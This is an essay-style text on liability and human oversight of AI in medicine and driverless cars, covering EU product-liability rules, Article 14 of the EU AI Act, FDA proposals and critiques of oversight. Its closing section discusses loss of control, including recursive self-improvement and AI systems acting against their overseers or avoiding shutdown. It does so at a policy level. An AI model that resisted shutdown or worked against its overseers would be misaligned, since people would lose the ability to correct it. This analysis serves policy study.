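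New EU rules on defective products, which apply from December 9, 2026, make clear that software, including AI, is a product. The 1985 directive they replace left this unclear. When judges decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after it goes on sale, so a company can't excuse a defect by saying that the system learned it later. A patient or pedestrian still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that the defect or link is likely.

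A small version of Matthias's gap remains. A company escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, unless the country has removed this defence. The defence is hard to meet because it depends on what was knowable, not on what the company knew. It would not have covered the pneumonia program that recognised the hospital, since a test on another hospital's X-rays exposed the flaw. The larger limit is that liability requires a defect. A program that misses a tumour is not defective if it performs as well as people are entitled to expect, so a patient whose tumour was one of the expected misses may get nothing.

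### Doctors against developers in the United States

American doctors' groups want to settle who is responsible before courts do. The FDA (2026) asked for comments by October 19 on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups replied that technology companies should be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them.

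Doctors would benefit from that rule, but the argument for it is good when the fault is in the model, since doctors don't have time to test a language model on thousands of cases. The argument is weaker for faults that only the hospital can see. A developer may not know that a hospital has bought new scanners and that the program's threshold no longer suits them. New California laws will make hospitals and clinics answer for clinical AI alongside developers, according to *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* (Pitts and Hennessy, 2026).

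The American Medical Association (AMA) has taken both positions within a month. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the AMA's October guidance on AI that performs clinical tasks tells providers to assign accountability by each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Matthias used a similar test to argue that nobody was responsible, but the AMA uses it to divide responsibility. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, describes a further framework that splits liability among physicians, developers and health systems. It also targets indemnification clauses, contract terms that make one party cover another's legal costs. These clauses matter because a law that makes the developer pay achieves little if the developer's standard contract makes the hospital cover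 the cost.

On November 9 the AMA's delegates went further. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the association will seek laws to protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation, and that it wants vendors, manufacturers or distributors to be liable when a defective product harms a patient. Protecting doctors who overrule an AI tool would remove the legal pressure to agree with it. But if the protection covered every refusal, it would also cover a doctor who ignored a correct warning without reading it, and in the Kenyan clinics, clinicians often had poor reasons for disregarding red alerts.

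The company behind IDx-DR accepted liability for its program's diagnoses years ago and carries malpractice insurance for them. That was a fairly easy promise because the program diagnoses one disease on its own, and the clinic's staff only take the photographs. When a doctor consults a language model, the doctor chooses which symptoms to mention and how to describe them, then decides what to do with the reply. If the diagnosis is wrong, a court will have to determine how much of the error came from the doctor's description.

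## From the concern to calls for responsible AI

Liability rules determine who pays after a machine hurts someone. People worried about AI in cars and medicine also want society to require oversight, explanation and accountability before anyone gets hurt. Their four premises describe a danger but don't establish which remedy to require. Someone can accept that a drug has serious side effects and still doubt that a proposed warning label would prevent any of them.

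The conclusion needs two more premises. The first, which few people would dispute, is that society should require measures that reduce serious harm without imposing unreasonable burdens. The second is that oversight, explanation and accountability are such measures. This second premise is a factual claim, and it may be true of one measure but not another, or in a clinic but not on a freeway.

### What the calls demand

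The European Commission appointed 52 experts to write its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019. Each of the guidelines' seven requirements addresses one of the concern's premises fairly well.

| Premise | Requirements that answer it |
|---|---|
| No person can step in in time | Human agency and oversight |
| People cannot fully explain or predict the decisions | Transparency |
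| Developers have not built the systems to respect the values at stake | Privacy and data governance; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being |
| Conduct can depart from human norms and do harm before anyone corrects it | Technical robustness and safety; accountability |

The experts did not expect a person to approve every decision, since they accepted that this is often neither possible nor desirable. They counted a person's power to decide when and whether to use a system as a form of oversight, and they held that systems people are less able to oversee need more testing and stricter governance. This largely answers the objection that it makes no sense to demand oversight of a machine that is too fast to oversee, but it also shifts most of the work from the supervisor to the testers.

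Besides catching the machine's errors, oversight can be a safeguard against people misusing AI. The 2019 principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describe it that way, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. For example, a hospital misuses an eye-screening program if it uses it on kinds of patients the program was never tested on, and a person could prevent that without knowing how to read a retina.

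In 2019, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena surveyed 84 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and other bodies. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84, and the documents differed widely on what each principle meant and required. The counts show that the people who write such documents had similar worries, but not whether any company changed what it built.

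### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 turned the demand for oversight into law for systems that it classes as high-risk. European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which has five paragraphs:

1. The provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.
2. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. It matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.
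3. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the organisation using it to carry out, or do both.
4. The people who do the overseeing must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.
5. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

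The five abilities in paragraph 4 can be compared with what a supervisor needs: information, skill, time, authority and a motive to keep watching.

| Clause | What the person must be able to do | Condition it supports |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Information |
| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much | Motive |
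| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Skill |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Authority |
| (e) | Interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state | Authority |

No clause guarantees enough time for oversight. A hospital could give a radiologist every ability on the list but assign her too many images to use those abilities. A regulator might decide that this was not "effective" oversight under paragraph 1, but that will remain uncertain until regulators and courts rule on what the word means. Clause (b) is also weaker than it looks, since physicians with 20 hours of training in AI still reasoned worse when researchers inserted errors into the AI's advice.

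The article is a somewhat awkward fit for a program that diagnoses alone. The staff who photograph retinas for such a program can't interpret the photographs, so nobody in the room can reverse the result. Paragraph 3 probably lets a clinic have an eye doctor check a sample of results instead, but it is unclear how large the sample must be.

Companies don't yet have to comply with the Act's high-risk duties. These were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting emergency patients, and in August 2027 for AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. *Article 14*, on a website that tracks the Act, now gives the start dates as December 2, 2027 for Annex III and August 2, 2028 for Annex I. The Commission had argued for a delay partly because the technical standards that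 companies would use to show compliance were not ready.

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) treats cars separately. It amends the EU's existing vehicle-approval regulations, and most of its high-risk duties, including the human oversight rule in Article 14, don't apply to vehicles directly. The European Commission only has to take those duties into account when it writes new rules for AI in vehicles. This is sensible, because regulators already approve cars before sale and nobody can supervise a driverless car second by second. But it means the EU's best-known oversight rule doesn't directly cover driverless cars, the example people cite most often to show why oversight is needed.

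### How the US drug regulator might test generative AI

American regulators have taken a different approach to medical programs that use generative AI. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that considers assessing them partly the way the medical profession assesses doctors. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that it is not guidance, even in draft, and doesn't address whether the agency already has the legal powers it would need. No medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way when MedTech Dive reported on the paper in September.

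The FDA would rate each function of a device on two scales, how independently it acts and how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: the program only informs, it directs someone to act, it acts under a clinician's supervision, or it acts alone. With separate ratings, an acne program that prescribes alone could rank below a stroke program that only advises. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two scales in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026).

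Testing would then have two parts. In benchmarking, the developer runs the program on standard tests of medical knowledge, safe behaviour, communication and performance on unfamiliar cases. In clinical confirmation, the developer shows that it works in realistic conditions. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes methods for this ranging from running the program on old patient records, to trials with actors playing patients, to a randomised trial if the risk justifies one. Another method is shadow deployment, in which the program runs on live cases without affecting anyone's care. British researchers did this with Google's mammography software and found that its threshold needed resetting.

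The FDA compares AI programs with doctors because nobody can test a program on everything a patient might type. Examiners don't test doctors on every case they may meet either, as the agency points out in a passage that Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* quotes. They test a sample of cases and infer how the doctor will handle the rest. That inference is safer with a doctor, because one who recognises appendicitis in an exam will usually recognise it when the patient uses different words. A language model may not, so a good benchmark would have to ask the same question in many ways. The inference is also less safe for a program because its model may change after the test. Many medical programs run on a general model from another company, which can change the model without asking the device's maker.

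After release, the maker might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for declining performance. In exchange, the FDA is considering whether to accept less certainty before a device goes on sale, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026).

Under this exchange, an error could harm patients before anyone finds it. If clinicians review a random share s of outputs and recognise every error they see, a recurring error will on average have affected 1/s patients by the time they first find it. With a 5% sample, that is 20 patients, however rare the error is, because a rarer error harms people more slowly but also takes longer to find. Twenty flawed drafts of X-ray reports may do little damage if a radiologist reads each one, but twenty wrong drug orders that nobody else checks could kill several people. So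 the FDA should be much more willing to make this exchange for programs that inform clinicians than for programs that act alone.

The FDA may never adopt this approach. Lenz notes that the agency has said before that data collected after release could fill gaps in the evidence, but has been reluctant to rely on them in practice. Lawyers also disagree about its powers. Lenz thinks the proposed testing before release fits existing processes, while the Mondaq article on the break from the past expects that the approach as a whole would almost certainly need new legislation. Others question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. American states license doctors, so treating software as a kind of clinician raises the question of whether the states or the FDA should regulate it. By November the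 FDA had received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*.

### Whether oversight rules make things worse

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks rules like Article 14 can do harm. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies on software that governments use to help make decisions. Some policies restrict decisions made by software alone, some stress that officials are free to disagree with it, and some require human input to be "meaningful", usually without defining the word.

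Green argues that people can't do what these policies ask of them, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. The policies then make it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system, since it can tell critics that a person has the final say. They also shift the blame for the system's mistakes from the agency and the developer to front-line staff.

Tempe illustrates both effects, although Green was writing about government software. The operator's presence made it seem acceptable to test unready software on a public road, and she was the only person to face criminal charges. The evidence from medicine is more mixed. Doctors miss many of a program's errors, as Green would predict, but Swedish radiologists working with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. It is also hard to show that oversight rules cause governments to adopt bad systems, because an agency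 that wanted the software might have bought it anyway.

A defender of human oversight can add that people are needed to hear appeals as well as to catch errors. If a program refuses a patient a place in an extra-care scheme, the patient needs an official who will listen to an appeal and can change the decision. The official only has to look properly at one case, where the patient has said what went wrong, rather than spot errors in thousands. This is a good reason for a right of appeal, but it doesn't justify relying on a person to check every output.

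Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and give evidence that any human check it proposes works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The demand for evidence is the most useful part, and hospitals could easily adopt it. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch a program's errors could plant some errors and report how many the doctors caught and how many correct answers they overturned. If the check adds more errors than it removes, the hospital shouldn't count it as a safeguard.

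### The cost of waiting

Critics of strict safety rules argue that delay kills people too. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled American road deaths up to 2070 under 500 scenarios. The scenarios varied in how quickly people adopt self-driving cars, how quickly the cars improve, how far people drive and how safe ordinary cars become. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of these scenarios.

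| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with the average driver | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Years until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths in this comparison. Early launch saved more lives in the long run in every scenario, and in the short run in most of them.

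Little of these savings comes from the cars being 10% safer at launch. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer had driven 80% of the miles that year, they would have prevented about 3,000 deaths, and cars 90% safer would have prevented about 27,000. In the early-launch scenario, the cars are 90% safer by 2035, long before most people have one. So nearly all the benefit comes from getting people into very safe cars sooner, and it depends on the assumption that cars improve faster when the public drives a lot of them. If a company can improve its cars just as well with a small fleet, delaying wide sales would lead to fewer additional deaths. Waymo achieved very low crash rates with a few thousand cars, though nobody knows whether a larger fleet would have reached them sooner.

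The researchers also acknowledged that it is hard to know when a car is 10% safer. At the 2013 death rate, a fleet that was 10% safer would have to drive roughly 22 billion miles before anyone could tell from deaths alone, with 95% confidence, that it was safer at all. At Waymo's present pace, that would take more than a century. In practice, a rule that allowed cars on the road once they were slightly safer than human drivers would allow cars that might be slightly less safe.

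Kalra thought the right time to introduce the cars was probably when they were somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect, because a backlash after a bad crash could halt the whole industry. RAND disclosed that her spouse ran a self-driving company and said this had no influence on the work. The scenario did not happen, since nobody could buy such a car in 2020, but the argument against demanding perfection still holds, and it applies to clinics too. Where diabetic patients never see an eye specialist, a program that finds 87 of every 100 cases is better than none, and each year of delay leaves those 87 people undiagnosed. The argument is much weaker against rules that let a machine onto the road but allow for its removal.

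### Whether principles can bind anyone

Some critics doubt that principles like those in the 2019 survey can change anything, because they are too vague to break. The way the terms are defined supports this criticism. In *Trustworthy and Responsible AI for Human-Centric Autonomous Decision-Making Systems*, Dehghani, Dibaji and colleagues (2024) complain that the field lacks agreed definitions, but their own are partly circular. They explain "explicability" as explainable and responsible AI, and responsible AI partly as making systems more explainable. A carmaker could endorse both and still not know how much room its cars should give a cyclist.

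In 2019 the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt compared AI ethics with medical ethics, which also rests on a few broad principles. He argued that principles work in medicine because doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe patients a duty of loyalty. Doctors also have a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and courts and licensing boards that can punish them. AI developers had almost none of this, and they often work for companies whose interests differ from those of the people their systems affect.

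This explains well why a list of principles does little on its own, but vague principles can still become binding. "Reasonable care" is vague too, and courts have defined it case by case, as the Washington court did when it decided that eye specialists should have tested a young woman for glaucoma. AI principles can become binding in the same way if somebody can enforce them. Article 14 also differs from the guidelines it grew out of because it can be enforced. A company that breaches it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher).

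### Other ways to control the machines

Several controls don't rely on a person noticing each mistake. People still have to do the testing, set the limits and give the orders, but they do this before or after the machine decides, when they have time to think.

| Control | What it is good at | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome trials, as for drugs | Showing whether people end up better off | Rare harms, and software that changes after the trial |
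| Limits on where and when a system may act | Keeping it out of conditions it can't handle | The system may fail to recognise the limit |
| Staged release | Catching common faults before they reach many people | Rare faults, and conditions that change later |
| Recall or suspension | Stopping a known fault from happening again | The first victims, and faults that nobody reports |

Outcome trials give the best evidence of benefit, and medicine doesn't require them of AI often enough. A 2024 study of more than 500 AI devices authorised by the FDA found no reported clinical validation data for about half (Medical Xpress, 2024). Most AI devices reach the American market by being shown to be substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. But trials are slow. The Swedish mammography trial began recruiting in 2021 and reported its main result in 2026, by which time a developer may have replaced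 the software several times. Regulators could reasonably require a trial for the first version of a high-stakes program and quicker tests for later ones.

Cars could go through trials as well, with a taxi company randomly sending either a driverless car or a human driver for each ride. At the rates in Waymo's comparison, five million miles of each would produce about 19 injury crashes with human drivers and three with driverless cars. That difference would be hard to attribute to chance, and random assignment would remove any doubt about whether the two drove the same routes. The result would cover injuries but not deaths, and only the streets in the trial.

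Limits on what a system may do, and when, are already common. IDx-DR is allowed to diagnose only one disease, and Tesla keeps its Cybercabs off the road late at night. Such limits are inexpensive and easy to understand. They work well when someone outside the machine enforces them, such as a clinic that photographs only diabetic patients. They work less well when the software has to recognise the limit itself, as the Waymos that drove into closed freeway lanes failed to do.

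Staged release limits the harm from a fault but does not prevent it, and its effectiveness depends on the number of people in each stage. If a fault affects a fraction p of patients, the chance that it shows up at least once among n patients is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault that affects one patient in 1,000, the chance is about 10% after 100 patients, 39% after 500 and 95% after 3,000. In Utah's acne pilot, the software moves to its loosest stage after 500 patients, which is enough to find common mistakes but not enough to reliably find rare ones.

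Recall and suspension are the most powerful controls because they don't require anyone to understand the fault. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on October 24, 2023, three weeks after the crash in San Francisco, and in 2026 the state barred Waymo from its freeways. Both orders took effect without anyone first repairing the software. But an authority can act only on what it knows. Cruise's report to NHTSA left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and a doctor who never learns that a program missed a tumour can't report it. Suspension therefore depends on a duty to report incidents and on penalties that make hiding one worse than admitting it.

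These controls make up for each other's weaknesses. Reporting can later pick up rare harms that a trial misses, and limits reduce the number of people hurt in the meantime. A person who checks each output can still add protection if there is time to check and evidence that the check works.

### Human control of AI in general

In late 2026 the demand for human control moved far beyond cars and clinics. On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree that humans will always keep control over AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails that Burnham wants them to adopt:

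- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Britain hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham's immediate worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little or no human involvement. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, had written that this prospect had come much closer in recent months. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute believes AI could advance faster than people's ability to control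 it, though this is "highly uncertain". The institute also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Experience with cars and clinics supports one part of this worry. The House of Lords Library, summarising the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system works against the people in charge of it, from passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing it properly. The operator in Tempe who looked at a phone, and the radiologists who looked less carefully when a program marked nothing, were small cases of passive loss. They could have intervened and had an obvious reason to, but they gave in to convenience or trusted the machine. People supervising far more capable systems would probably be prone to the same lapses.

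Correction has also been slow. More than a year after Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses, the company and the regulator still disagreed about whether the repair had worked. That fault was visible, the system did only one job, the buses had cameras, and investigators were already involved. Investigators would have more behavior to examine and less time to do it with an AI that does thousands of jobs and changes every few months.

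Neither example provides much evidence about active loss of control. A robotaxi doesn't plan to avoid being switched off, and driving software doesn't design its successor. California could take Waymo off its freeways because one company ran the cars, needed the state's permission and obeyed the order. The cars were also easy to do without, since people could drive themselves. A clinic can switch off its retinal scanner for the same reason, as long as somebody there still knows how to find an eye specialist. A general model may meet none of these conditions. Once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, no regulator can recall the copies, and a government may be unwilling to turn off a model that it or the economy has come to depend on.

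The success of recalls and suspensions and the failures of drivers and doctors are both only weak evidence about whether governments could control much more capable AI. The cases do suggest what to protect while systems are still narrow, such as the authority to stop them, incident reports that regulators can trust, and people who can do the work without AI.

International agreement is harder to arrange than anything car regulators have had to. California needed nobody else's consent to close its freeways to Waymo, but a limit on using AI to build more capable AI would do little if companies could continue the work in another country. President Donald Trump had dismissed the need for international guardrails in September, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), and many of the companies the compact would have to cover are American.
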